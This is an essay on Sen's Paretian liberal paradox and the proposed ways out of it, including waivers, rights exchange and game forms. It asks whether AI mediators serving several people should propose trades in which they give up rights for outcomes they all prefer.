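# Should AI mediators help people trade away their rights to reach outcomes they all prefer?

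## How individual rights can conflict with what everyone prefers

The liberal paradox is a theorem in social choice theory, the field that studies how a group can get from its members' preferences to a single decision. The economist Amartya Sen proved it in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He showed that if a society guarantees two of its members the final word over one small private matter each, it cannot also guarantee that it will avoid results that everyone, including those two, likes less than some available alternative.

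A common answer to Sen is that people in this position can bargain. If both prefer a different outcome, each can agree not to use a right if the other does the same. For most of the theorem's history, this was a point about contracts in general. It has become more practically relevant with AI systems that serve several people at once, since a system with information about each person's preferences could identify such a bargain and suggest it. Whether it should do so depends largely on what goes wrong in Sen's case.

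A principal is a person on whose behalf an assistant acts. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, also applies the term to teams and organisations, and adds that the agent is accountable to its principal. Most assistants have one principal at a time. An assistant with several may become a mediator, a person or system that helps two or more parties reach an agreement and may suggest its terms.

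### Unanimity and rights in Sen's model

The "Paretian" in Sen's title refers to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by their own preferences. A situation is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible. A Pareto efficient outcome can be very unequal. If two children share ten dollars and each cares only about the money they get, giving all ten to one child is efficient, because any other division would leave that child with less. Giving each child two dollars and throwing away the other six is inefficient, because both could have more.

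In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture, Sen traces economists' heavy reliance on the Pareto test to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that comparing one person's happiness with another's had no scientific basis. From the 1940s, a "new welfare economics" therefore used the test as its only criterion of improvement, since it requires no such comparisons. The test can't determine whether a change is an improvement when some people gain and others lose. Sen challenged its use in cases where everyone gains, which had seemed beyond dispute.

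A right gives a person a say over some matter that others may not override merely because they prefer a different result. Sen began with everyday examples. If you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them, even if most of the community would prefer white. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly is also up to you, even if a "nosey" majority would prefer otherwise.

To fit this into the theory, Sen treats an outcome as a full description of how things stand, including the colour of everybody's walls. Suppose outcomes x and y are identical except that your walls are pink in x and white in y. You have a right over the colour of your walls if you are decisive over that pair, meaning that whenever you prefer one outcome to the other, society ranks it higher, whatever anyone else thinks. The formal condition requires only that each right-holder be decisive over some pair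 of outcomes, whether or not they differ in a personal matter. This makes the theorem stronger, because it holds however one draws the boundary of the personal sphere.

A rule, in this setting, takes everyone's rankings of the outcomes and produces a ranking for society. The social ranking must always leave at least one outcome with nothing above it, so that there is something to choose. Sen imposed three conditions on the rule:

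- Unrestricted preferences: the rule has to work for any rankings people might have, however odd or spiteful.
- The weak Pareto principle: if every member of society prefers x to y, society ranks x above y. (It is weak because it applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same outcome.)
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of outcomes.

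No rule meets all three conditions. The conflict arises because the last condition requires two right-holders. If there were only one, a rule that copied that person's ranking would honour both the right and every unanimous preference.

### The proof, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Sen's example uses D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which a London jury had cleared of obscenity in 1960. There is one copy and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or no one does.

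Prude thinks the book indecent and would like it left unread. If someone must read it, though, Prude would sooner suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, and would like even more to see Prude made to read it. Leaving it unread strikes Lewd as a waste. Their rankings are therefore:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
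| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Each person is decisive over whether he himself reads the book or leaves it unread. The proof compares the outcomes two at a time.

1. "Lewd reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what Lewd does. Lewd prefers to read, so Lewd's right places "Lewd reads" above "no one reads".
2. "No one reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does. Prude prefers not to read, so Prude's right places "no one reads" above "Prude reads".
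3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". The weak Pareto principle places "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

Together, these rankings put "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" above "no one reads", and "no one reads" above "Prude reads", so each outcome ranks below another. Leaving the book unread overrides Lewd's right, and giving it to Prude overrides Prude's. Giving it to Lewd respects both rights, but both men would rather Prude had it.

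The same construction works for any two rights. If one person is decisive between x and y and another between z and w, and all four outcomes are different, there are preferences that produce a conflict. Because preferences are unrestricted, we can suppose that the first person ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y. Both prefer y to z, so y goes above z. The second person's right puts z above w, and both prefer w to x, so w goes above x, which makes the ranking a cycle. If the two pairs share one outcome, the argument takes only three steps, as in the Chatterley case. If both people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

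Sen's theorem rests on few assumptions. Kenneth Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem of 1951, which concerns voting and similar procedures, requires that society's ranking be fully transitive and that the choice between two options not depend on anyone's view of a third. Sen's theorem requires neither, as *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) points out when it applies the theorem to training language models on human ratings.

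### Two neighbours and the colours of their houses

The Chatterley case is an awkward guide to bargaining because, as Marc Masat observed in 2014, Prude can avoid the worse outcome on his own. Prude knows that Lewd will read the book if he leaves it lying there. He would rather read it himself, so he picks it up first. Both men prefer this to Lewd's reading it, and neither has had to promise anything.

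An example attributed to the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that this way out of the conflict fails. Alice and Bob are neighbours, and each has the right to choose the colour of their own house. Alice loves blue and hates red, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. They detest each other so much that Alice would accept a red house if Bob had to live in a yellow one, and Bob would accept a yellow house if Alice had to live in a red one. In the table, the first number in each cell is Alice's and the second is Bob's. The numbers show only the order of preference, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst.

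| | Bob paints green | Bob paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Alice paints blue | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Alice paints red | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Bob paints his house green, Alice gets 1 from painting hers blue and 0 from painting it red. If he paints it yellow, she gets 3 from blue and 2 from red. So she does better with blue whatever Bob does. Bob likewise does better with green, which gives him 1 rather than 0 if Alice's house is blue and 3 rather than 2 if it is red. When both use their rights as they please, they end up with blue and green, worth 1 to each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would get 2 from red and yellow, the outcome in which neither insists on the colour he or she likes.

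The table also contains Sen's circle. Bob's right ranks blue and green above blue and yellow, Alice's right ranks blue and yellow above red and yellow, and both of them prefer red and yellow to blue and green.

Going first does not help now. If Alice paints her house red as an opening gesture, Bob still does best with green, and she is left with the outcome she likes least. She would have made a waiver, which means giving up the use of a right in a particular case without handing the right to anyone else. A waiver by one neighbour alone makes that neighbour worse off. Both gain only if each waives in exchange for the other's waiver. This exchange is a rights trade, an agreement in which someone gives up a right, or its use, in return for something.

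### Nosy preferences and external effects

Both examples depend on nosy preferences, which are preferences about what other people do in matters that are theirs to decide. Julian Blau showed in 1975 that Sen's conflict cannot arise without them. The conflict in Alice's case would disappear if she cared only about her own house. If Lewd didn't care what Prude reads, he would want the book for himself, and the two would no longer agree that Prude should have it.

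The conflict between Alice and Bob also depends on each of them caring more about the colour of the other's house than about the colour of their own. Suppose Alice still prefers Bob's house to be yellow but cares more about her own. Listing her house's colour first, she then ranks the outcomes as blue and yellow, blue and green, red and yellow, red and green. If Bob's priorities change in the same way, both of them prefer blue and green to red and yellow. Using their rights leads them to blue and green, and there is no other outcome that they both prefer.

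When one person's choice affects another's welfare, economists call it an external effect. Factory smoke is the usual example, and overfishing is another. The classic argument that competitive markets reach Pareto efficient outcomes assumes that people care only about what they themselves consume, so it fails when there are external effects. Alice's blue paint affects Bob roughly as smoke affects the people downwind, except that it bothers him only because he dislikes her. Whether such a preference deserves the same weight as a complaint about smoke is a separate moral question, and the theorem does not depend on the answer.

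Two early critics of Sen, Hillinger and Lapham, held that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice once a person's choice affects the welfare of others. Sen's 1971 reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, is hard to resist on the logic. The typical liberal problem arises when a person wants to read a book or wear a dress and other people think it should not happen. On the critics' definition, the person's freedom lapses as soon as anyone objects. Such a principle, which Sen called an "empty box", can never conflict with the Pareto principle because it demands nothing that the Pareto principle does not already demand. For rights to add anything to the Pareto principle, they have to hold against at least some of what other people want, which brings back the conflict.

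### Sen's moral and the appeal of a trade

Sen concluded that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle". Someone with even mildly liberal values may have to stop treating Pareto efficiency as always binding. This conclusion was uncomfortable for economists, many of whom had seen the Pareto principle as an expression of individual liberty. Sen also thought that in practice the protection of personal liberty might depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect one another's personal choices. Preferences like Alice's and Bob's would be rare in a society of such people.

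Sen had softened his conclusion somewhat by the time of his Nobel lecture, which treats the claims of liberty and unanimity as limiting each other and the balance between them as a matter for judgement. He thinks it would help to know how the people involved would themselves trade personal liberty against getting more of what they want overall. A mediator who asked Alice and Bob about this would be collecting the right kind of information. He does not think it helps to measure how strongly people feel. Alice has a claim over her walls because they are hers, and a neighbour does not gain a better claim by having more intense feelings about them.

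The lecture also separates two aspects of liberty that people value. The opportunity aspect is being able to get what one would choose in one's private life, and the process aspect is being in charge of the choice oneself, whatever the result. If Alice freely agrees to a red house, she has been in charge throughout, so her liberty seems intact on the process view. But she loses opportunity, because she has to live with a colour she hates in the one domain where the right was supposed to secure her what she likes. Sen thinks that neither aspect can be left out, while support for contracts as a way out of the paradox rests mostly on the process aspect.

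That enthusiasm is strong among classical liberals. Pedro Schwartz, an economist and former student of Sen's, complained in an essay for Econlib that Sen's framework contained voting rules but no property. If Lewd owned the only copy, Schwartz argued, he could sell it unread to Prude for a considerable price. Prude would lock it away, Lewd would have the money, and both would be content. This solution adds money to the story, and it works only if Prude will pay more than the reading is worth to Lewd. The theorem still holds for the three original outcomes. But the sale shows why so many readers have found the paradox less alarming than Sen did. People who can exchange their rights need not be stuck with an outcome they all like less, and Gibbard himself later proposed a version of liberal rights that people can give up.

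### The argument for letting an AI mediator propose the trade

Alice and Bob are not on speaking terms, so if trade is the way out, an assistant that serves them both might be useful for suggesting it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task of such an assistant as a maximisation. Each user's satisfaction gets a weight, and the assistant picks the action with the highest weighted total from among those that a set of fixed rules allows. Without any rules, the assistant will never choose blue and green for the two houses, because both neighbours are better off with red and yellow, which therefore has a higher total under any positive weights. But that total takes no account of each neighbour's right to choose the colour of their own house. If the rules protect that right, the assistant has to deliver blue and green, which leaves both users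 worse off than they could have been. Whoever designs the assistant therefore faces the conflict that Sen's theorem describes.

A mediator can avoid both results by leaving the rights in place and proposing the exchange to the people who hold them. Present systems already do something like this on a small scale. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had volunteers play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. A language model played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a harsh review of the other. The disputes had either no mediator, a hired human mediator or an AI mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the two reviews and an apology, and were there to help them reach a voluntary agreement. The AI mediators sent significantly more messages suggesting trade-offs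 than the human ones.

Much of what the parties negotiated over in that experiment was of the kind that interests Sen. A customer who takes down an honest review in return for a refund, for example, has given up the use of a right to speak. Current models can evidently find and propose such trades, but the evidence that the suggestions improved outcomes is weaker. In disputes where the parties had a lot to gain from trading, the AI's advantage over human mediators in the parties' combined result was only marginally significant, and the human mediators were novices.

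The case for letting AI mediators help people trade away their rights can be set out as an argument with seven premises. Each premise is a condition that a deal must meet, and the argument covers only deals that meet all seven. The conclusion is modest in one respect, since the mediator only proposes a deal and any party may refuse it. The argument also assumes that a mediator's job includes telling the people it serves about deals they would all welcome.

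1. The parties all prefer the other outcome. They prefer it to their fallback, which is what each will in fact get if they reach no agreement. For Alice and Bob the fallback is blue and green.
2. Each party may give up the right in question. Some rights may be inalienable, meaning that the holder cannot validly sell them or give them up, even willingly. The deal must not include any of these.
3. Bargaining can find the deal. Transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, writing an agreement and checking that people keep it, are low enough with the mediator's help for the parties to get there.
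4. The parties can keep the deal. Once Bob's house is yellow, Alice would still gain by painting hers blue, so something has to hold her to her word.
5. Consent is free and informed. The parties understand what they are giving up, and nobody has threatened them into it. Telling a threat from an offer requires a moral baseline, which is what a party is entitled to without the deal. It can differ from the fallback, for example when one side has arranged for the other's fallback to be bad.
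6. The deal does not harm outsiders. Alice and Bob have other neighbours, who will have to look at a red house beside a yellow one.
7. The mediator is faithful. It represents each principal's wishes accurately, favours none of them, and serves no hidden interest of its own or of the company that runs it.
8. Therefore the mediator should propose the deal.

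## Giving up a right by agreement

The argument's second premise is that each party may give up the right in question. People can do this in several ways, which differ in how much control they keep afterwards. Suppose Alice, who loves blue, ends up with a red house.

| | What Alice does | What Bob can claim | What Alice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the right | Paints the house red on a whim | Nothing | The full choice, at any time |
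| Waiver | Gives up blue for this repainting | A red house this time | The choice at every later repainting |
| Promise | Tells Bob she will not choose blue for ten years | That she keep her word | The right itself, though she owes it to Bob not to use it unless he releases her |
| Transfer | Hands Bob the say over her colour for good | Any colour he likes, against her wishes if need be | Nothing |

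A rights trade needs a waiver, a promise or a transfer, because Bob cannot rely on Alice happening not to use her right. A waiver and a promise look much alike when the right concerns Alice's own actions, but they differ when it protects her from other people. If Alice lets Bob read one of her letters, she has waived her privacy for that letter, and he does no wrong by reading it. If she only promises not to complain, he still invades her privacy by reading it.

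### The appeal to freedom of contract

The contractual reply to Sen is that a right includes the power to give it up. Gibbard described a libertarian tradition in which people may use their rights or bargain them away as they think best, and the economist James Buchanan and the political philosopher Brian Barry made similar arguments. On this view, if Alice agrees to a red house in return for Bob living in a yellow one, she uses a power that came with her right, so nobody has overridden that right. The view also implies that forbidding the deal to protect her right would give her less say over the color of her own house.

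Economists apply the same idea well beyond Sen's problem. In *Coercion contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) calls it the principle of free contract, under which the government should not stop adults from voluntarily agreeing to an exchange that has no bad effects on anyone outside it, though the paper is mainly about the exceptions. Basu's 1984 paper is titled *The right to give up rights*. The phrase is useful because it describes the power to give up a right as a further right, which a society could grant or withhold.

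An essay from FEE, an American organisation that promotes free markets, calls such powers "meta-rights" and argues that ordinary rights are worth much less without them. Someone who owned a car but could never sell it, give it away or scrap it would be stuck with it for life. The argument is convincing for cars, since much of a car's value to its owner comes from being able to sell it, but less convincing for the choice of what to read, which most people would value nearly as much if they could never sell it.

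Other critics, including Robert Nozick and Peter Bernholz in 1974, objected to Sen's definition of a right. They thought of a right as control over one's own choice, with no guarantee about how society ranks the results. Their approach, which Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden later developed, is also relevant to trading rights, but it needs its own formal tools. Gibbard kept Sen's framework and tried to add the power to give up a right.

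### Gibbard's waiver rule

Gibbard published his rule in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). The economist Kotaro Suzumura restates and criticises it in several of the papers collected in Suzumura (2007), *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. Take two available outcomes, x and y, that differ only in some personal matter of one individual, and suppose that this person prefers x. Ordinarily the person's right to x over y rules y out. Under Gibbard's rule the right lapses if there is a chain of available outcomes, y₁, y₂ and so on, that meets these conditions:

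- The chain ends at x.
- The person likes y₁ no better than y, and y₁ is not y itself.
- Each outcome in the chain beats the next one, either because everybody prefers it or because somebody else prefers it and has a right to it over the next one.

The chain is easier to follow backwards from x. If the person insists on x, society can still move step by step to y₁ through other people's rights and unanimous preferences. Since y₁ is no better than y, the person would gain nothing by insisting, so the right lapses. A right that does not lapse still rules out y, as does a unanimous preference for another option over y.

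For the two houses, with Alice's colour first in each pair, the rule works as follows.

1. Alice's right to blue and yellow over red and yellow lapses. If she insists on blue, Bob's right to green leads to blue and green, which she likes less than red and yellow.
2. Bob's right to red and green over red and yellow lapses too, since Alice's right to blue would lead from red and green to blue and green, which he likes less than red and yellow.
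3. Alice's right to blue and green over red and green stands. Red and green is her worst outcome, so insisting on blue cannot leave her as badly off. This rules out red and green. Bob's right to green when Alice's house is blue stands for the same reason and rules out blue and yellow.
4. Both prefer red and yellow to blue and green, which rules out blue and green.

Only red and yellow remains, the outcome that a contract between the neighbours would aim for.

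In the book case, only Prude loses his right, which is to leave the book unread rather than read it himself. If no one reads it, Lewd can use his own right to read it, and Prude likes that less than reading it himself. Lewd keeps his right to read the book rather than leave it unread. If he insists on it, both men would prefer that Prude read the book instead, which is Lewd's favourite outcome, and Prude could then use his right to leave it unread. That returns Lewd to his starting point, which the rule does not count as a loss. Suzumura explains in a related case that someone who returns to the starting point still holds the right, while someone who ends up at a different outcome may be stuck there. Prude therefore reads the book, because Lewd's right rules out leaving it unread and both men's preference rules out Lewd's reading it.

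Gibbard proved that, whatever people prefer, at least one outcome is not ruled out, provided that each person's private matters can vary independently of everyone else's. Suppose every outcome were ruled out. Following each outcome to the one that rules it out would then lead round in a circle. If Alice's right rules out an outcome y in the circle and has not lapsed, she must strictly prefer any outcome that other people's steps lead to next over y, unless they lead back to y itself. A second step of hers would therefore start from an outcome she prefers to y, but continuing round the circle, the same reasoning would require her to prefer y to that outcome, which is a contradiction. So each person's right supplies at most one step, which starts from that person's worst outcome in the circle. No unanimous preference can lead to such an outcome, so every step must come from somebody's right.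 But each right changes only its holder's own affairs. If Alice's one step repaints her house, no other step can change it back, so the circle cannot return to its starting point.

### Waivers that nobody makes

Suzumura found the result for the houses "rather hard to swallow". He asks why people should get a wall colour that they dislike regardless of what the other person chooses. Under his own rule, each neighbour gets the colour he or she likes if at least one of them is a "liberal", meaning someone who does not want his preferences to count where they conflict with other people's rights. He concedes that this sets aside the tradition of free contract, but does not think that makes it unreasonable here.

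The tradition of free contract supports Gibbard's result less than it seems to, because his rule involves no contract. A waiver, in his sense, follows from everybody's rankings. Nobody tells Alice that her right to blue has lapsed or asks whether she would give it up for a yellow house next door. The book case does not even involve an exchange, since Prude's right lapses while Lewd keeps his and gets the result he likes best. In an actual negotiation, Prude might hold out for something in return.

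Alice's reasoning under the rule can also be wrong. She loses her right to blue and yellow because Bob would respond to blue by painting green. That makes sense if Bob can repaint after seeing her choice. If each of them paints once, without knowing the other's choice, he can't respond to hers, and she does better with blue whichever colour he picks.

Some rights also hold even when a person wants them violated. In a 1992 paper, Suzumura, Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik describe a Hindu who wants to be a martyr and would like the government to execute him for his religion. If the government did so, it would still violate his right not to be persecuted. The same is true of someone who secretly hopes to be arrested without a warrant. Neither person has waived a right just by wanting this, and whether they could waive it by signing a form depends on whether the right is inalienable.

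An assistant that knew both neighbours' rankings could apply Gibbard's rule and order the red and yellow paint, but it would be treating the neighbours as parties to an agreement that neither had made. Sen doubted that people who prefer the other outcome would necessarily want a contract to bring it about. If he is right, the assistant cannot tell from the rankings alone whether Alice would have agreed.

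### Kelly's objection and the return of impossibility

Jerry Kelly objected in 1976 that Gibbard's rule makes people give up rights too easily. Under the rule, Alice's right lapses even if insisting on it would leave her as well off as before. Kelly thought a cautious person should waive a right only when insisting on it could make things worse. He also proposed that people should keep a right if they could repair the damage from insisting on it by a further move of their own, unless others could then undo the repair.

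Suzumura proved in 1980 that these changes bring the impossibility back, even without the Pareto principle, although Kelly had expected them to make no significant difference to Gibbard's theorems. In a version of Suzumura's counterexample, Alice and Bob each choose blue or green for their own house. Alice wants the houses to match, preferably in blue, but if they differ, she doesn't care which is which. Bob wants them to differ, preferably with his own house blue, but if they match, he doesn't care which colour they share. Whenever the colours match, Bob wants to change his, and whenever they differ, Alice wants to change hers. Whoever changes first ends up no better or worse off once the other responds. Every right therefore lapses under Gibbard's rule and any pair of colours is allowed, while under Kelly's every right stands, and together the rights rule out all four outcomes.

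Suzumura defends Gibbard's treatment of these ties on the grounds that working out what others will do takes a great deal of information, so exercising a right may not be worth the trouble unless it brings a gain. But when he combined this treatment with Kelly's idea about repairing the damage, the combination failed on the same example. A version that protected only people whose preferences about their own affairs did not depend on anyone else's choices also failed once there were three or more people and the Pareto principle was added.

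So whether Gibbard's approach works depends on small details of how people are supposed to reason about each other. An actual agreement depends much less on these details, because Alice and Bob can decide for themselves whether ending up no better or worse off is a reason to give up a right.

### Harel and Nitzan's exchange of rights

Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan proposed in 1987 that the parties swap the rights themselves. In the book case, each man cares more about the other's reading than about his own. Each man's own right covers a choice between two outcomes that are closer together in his ranking than his best and worst, which are covered by the other's right. So they swap. Prude now decides whether Lewd reads the book or no one does, and chooses no one. Lewd decides whether Prude reads it or no one does, and chooses Prude. Both men still prefer Prude's reading it to Lewd's, so Prude's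 reading it ranks first, no one's reading it second, and Lewd's reading it last, with no circle.

The exchange also works for the houses. If Alice controls the colour of Bob's house and he controls hers, she picks yellow for his, whatever colour hers is, and he picks red for hers. Neither can gain by going back on this outcome, whereas after a mutual waiver Alice would still be better off repainting her house blue. The drawback is that each has to live with whatever colour the other wants. If Bob later decides that orange would annoy Alice more than red, she can't stop him from choosing it for her house.

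Suzumura's ethical objection rests on that loss of control. He argues that letting one man decide what another may read, according to the first man's preferences, is paternalism, which liberals may well regard as the worst kind of despotism. The charge does not quite fit the swap, because both men agreed to it, and paternalism usually means interfering with people who have not agreed. The objection is much stronger against a permanent transfer, because Lewd may come to want the book for different reasons, and Prude could still keep it from him.

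Suzumura's logical objection needs an example with five outcomes, v, w, x, y and z. The first person has the right to decide between x and y, and between v and z. The second has the right to decide between v and x, and between w and z. If we draw a line between the outcomes in each pair, the lines form an open chain, y–x–v–z–w, and rights arranged this way never conflict with one another, whatever the two people prefer. For certain preferences, however, Harel and Nitzan's scheme lets the two swap y for z, which gives the first a new right to decide between x and z and the second a new right to decide between w and y. Now x, z and v form a ring. The trade was meant to remove a conflict, but if the first person came to rank x above z and z above v, while the second still preferred v to x, society could not honour all their rights even if it ignored the Pareto principle.

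*Can reallocation of rights help to avoid the Paretian Liberal Paradox* (Breyer, 1990) also took up the question. Suzumura concluded that the scheme did not resolve Sen's paradox. His example means that a mediator proposing transfers would have to check the new set of rights as a whole, including for preferences that the parties do not yet have. It does not show that every transfer causes trouble, and the swap of control over house colours creates no ring like the one in his example.

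### Rights as permitted moves in a game

Sugden (1985) argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty. Nozick instead held that people exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world. If someone has the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, outcomes in which they live in New York are no longer among those society ranks.

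Gärdenfors, Sugden and others turned this into a formal model. A game form is a game without the players' preferences. It lists the players, the strategies open to each, the possible outcomes, and which outcome each combination of strategies produces. The model represents rights by marking some strategies as permitted and others as forbidden. For example, Nozick may choose either state, and nobody may force him to live in New York at gunpoint or harass him for choosing Massachusetts.

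Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura supported this approach with an example about shirts. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants to match and the second wants to differ, and each dresses without knowing the other's plans or tastes. The first would most like both to wear white, but his worst result is to wear white while the other wears blue. To avoid that, he puts on blue. The second is equally cautious and puts on white. The first would now rather be in white, and if Sen's definition makes him decisive between white and blue when the other wears white, society has violated his right. Yet he chose his own shirt and no one interfered, so it is hard to see what right of his anyone has violated.

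In this model, people can always exercise their rights together. If Alice wants the houses to match and Bob wants them to differ, each can pick a colour, and their choices determine the result. But rights still conflict with unanimity, because the original neighbours, choosing freely, end up with blue and green. *Buchanan as classical liberal* makes the same point in general terms, that people can always exercise rights of this kind but may get a result nobody wants. In Sen's version, no rule can meet all the conditions, whereas game forms provide workable rules that can still lead people to an outcome they would all like to change.

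Letting people choose the rules unanimously doesn't help either. Suzumura constructs a case with two possible systems. In one, society picks a common religion. In the other, each person chooses a religion and decides whether to read a certain book. Two people both prefer the second system and get it, but when they use their freedom, they reach an outcome that both like less than another available one. He thinks Sen's problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

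Game forms have their own weakness, which Pattanaik and Xu (2006) illustrate with an example in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because he is a Muslim. The dismissal is the same move whatever her reason, so a list of permitted moves that leaves out motives cannot show whether it violates his right. Pattanaik and Xu think this problem affects nearly all rights to do something, because such rights also forbid others to punish people for using them.

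### What a right-holder may trade

The account that treats rights as permitted moves supports the premise more than the others do, but less than the contractual reply needs. Alice may paint her house red for any reason, including that Bob will then paint his yellow. Her right therefore already allows her to paint it red as her side of a deal.

If Alice binds herself in advance, she goes further, because she loses an option she would otherwise still have. Game forms can represent this. In another of Suzumura's examples, you may go to someone's party only if the host has invited you, so the host's move changes what you may do next. Alice's signature could similarly remove blue from the colours she is permitted to choose. But a game form without that signature is just as coherent. Suzumura separates the structure of a right from the question of why a society should grant it, and the power to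 bind oneself belongs to the second question. This power is Basu's right to give up rights, and it needs its own justification.

Giving up a right over paint color is easy to justify. The stakes are small, Alice understands them, and a waiver for one repainting leaves her free to choose blue the next time. A promise covering the rest of her life would need a stronger justification, and transferring the right would need a stronger one still. This reasoning does not automatically extend to protections like the one against religious persecution, which hold whatever the person prefers.

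The premise is therefore most secure when a right is a choice among options and its holder actually agrees to give up that choice in a stated case. Gibbard's rule can still help a mediator find deals to suggest. It picks out red and yellow from the neighbours' rankings alone, and the mediator can then ask Alice and Bob whether they want the exchange.

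## Preferring an outcome and wanting to trade a right for it

Alice and Bob both prefer a red house next to a yellow one to the blue and green houses they have now. Sen thought it was a mistake to infer that they would both accept a deal to repaint, because two people can prefer an outcome without wanting to bring it about by contract.

### Why Lewd might decline the contract

In 1992 Sen wrote that he saw no reason why rights of this kind should not in general be open to exchange. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) records this concession, though it is otherwise critical of him. Sen questioned whether the parties would want the exchange. Lewd would enjoy the thought of Prude struggling through the novel, but he may also think that Prude's reading is none of his business, and care about that more than about his own amusement. If so, he makes no offer and turns down any that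 Prude makes. Sen wrote that the contract need not come about if people "attach some importance to minding their own business".

The reply depends on what "preference" means. On the desire reading, Lewd prefers whichever outcome he would enjoy more or think better for himself. On the choice reading, he prefers whatever he would choose after taking everything into account, including his principles. Economists usually use the choice reading, on which Lewd's refusal shows that he does not prefer the outcome in which Prude reads the book. The two men then disagree, so the Pareto principle does not apply and the paradox disappears. The paradox survives a refusal only on the desire reading, where both men would be happier with the deal that one of them turned down. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, acknowledged that thinking about the paradox can affect how one interprets "preference" and "unanimity".

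Chang is not disturbed by the conflict that remains, because a Pareto improvement loses its moral force if someone it is supposed to benefit would, all things considered, rather go without it. Sen could make his point with only one person. Someone might leave a book unread out of moral commitment even though she would be happier reading it, and no liberal would make her read it. This seems right, but it makes the argument for rights trades harder to establish. If only considered choices carry moral force, evidence about what Alice and Bob would enjoy cannot show that they both prefer the deal in the sense that matters.

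Refusing a contract also doesn't always reveal how someone ranks the outcomes. Alice might be pleased if a mix-up at the paint shop left her house red and Bob's yellow, and still find it petty to bargain for his discomfort. Ranking only the colours hides this difference, but in Sen's framework we could treat "red and yellow by agreement" and "red and yellow by accident" as different outcomes. Alice may prefer the accident to blue and green, but prefer blue and green to the agreement.

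Sen also described the dilemma of whether a liberal like Lewd ought to trade, as a matter of personal behaviour. If Lewd hesitates for the sake of Prude's freedom not to read, Chang argues, Prude can answer that he himself is asking to waive it. Lewd would have to appeal to his own freedom to read instead. Barry thought that liberalism leaves people free to trade their rights and gives Lewd no reason to refuse. Even if Barry is right, Lewd is free to act on his scruple. Prude can try to argue him out of it, but a mediator who did so would be taking Prude's side.

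### Sugden's answer to Sen's defence

In 1983 Sen defended his framework with a broad account of liberty. He judged a person's liberty by comparing what happens with what that person would have chosen, whether or not they do the choosing. Suppose Alice is in hospital when her house needs repainting, and the painters use blue because they know she would want it. On this account they have served her liberty, although she hasn't chosen anything.

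Sugden answered in 1985 that liberty concerns the choices open to people, and that a result can match their preferences without their having had any choice. On that view, Lewd is also using his freedom when he refuses the contract. No one has interfered with him, even if both men would have enjoyed the other result more. Sugden's answer counts against Sen's theorem as a statement about liberty, but it supports Sen's practical point about contracts. It also gives an assistant less room to act on its own. If an assistant knew what Alice would choose and arranged it without asking, it could be serving her liberty under the broad account, but under Sugden's it would have taken the choice from her.

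### Leaving nosy preferences out of social judgements

Another way to deal with Sen's conflict is to disregard nosy preferences when judging which outcome is better for society. Chang, a legal scholar, starts from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about which goods or opportunities other people get. A white applicant's preference for a law school that excludes black students is personal if he favours the exclusion because it improves his own chances, and external if he favours it out of contempt for black people. Alice's wish that Bob live in a yellow house is also external.

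The case for leaving out external preferences is strongest when they are ugly. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If all satisfactions count, removing the minority could be the better policy. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real prejudice is never intense enough for this. Chang points out that the intensity hardly matters, because a larger majority with milder prejudice could produce the same total. Giving the prejudice less weight would not help either, since a still larger majority would offset this.

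Dworkin called including external preferences double counting, because a person's prospects would depend on how much others like him as well as on what they want for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that leaving them out was undercounting, which treats the people who hold them as less than equal. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove. He prefers the argument that we add up everyone's preferences because everyone deserves equal concern, and that a wish for someone else to have less, or for one's own group to have more, goes against that reason.

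But ignoring what people want does not look very liberal. *Bendy Rulers*, in the London Review of Books, argues against Sen that if liberalism means satisfying the preferences people actually have, it should treat preferences about other people like any others. If liberalism rules those preferences out, then they are what conflicts with it, and Sen is wrong to blame the Pareto principle.

Chang proposes that external preferences count when everyone gains, but may be left out when one person would gain and another lose. If Bob objects to painting his house yellow, disregarding Alice's wish that he do so only means that he does not owe it to her. If Bob is willing, disregarding her wish would amount to telling her what she should want. The proposal also gives Chang an answer to Sen's complaint that under Gibbard's waiver rule the axe "falls invariably on personal rights". An external preference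 overrides only a personal preference that the same person already ranks lower. Alice, for example, cares more about the colour of Bob's house than about the colour of her own.

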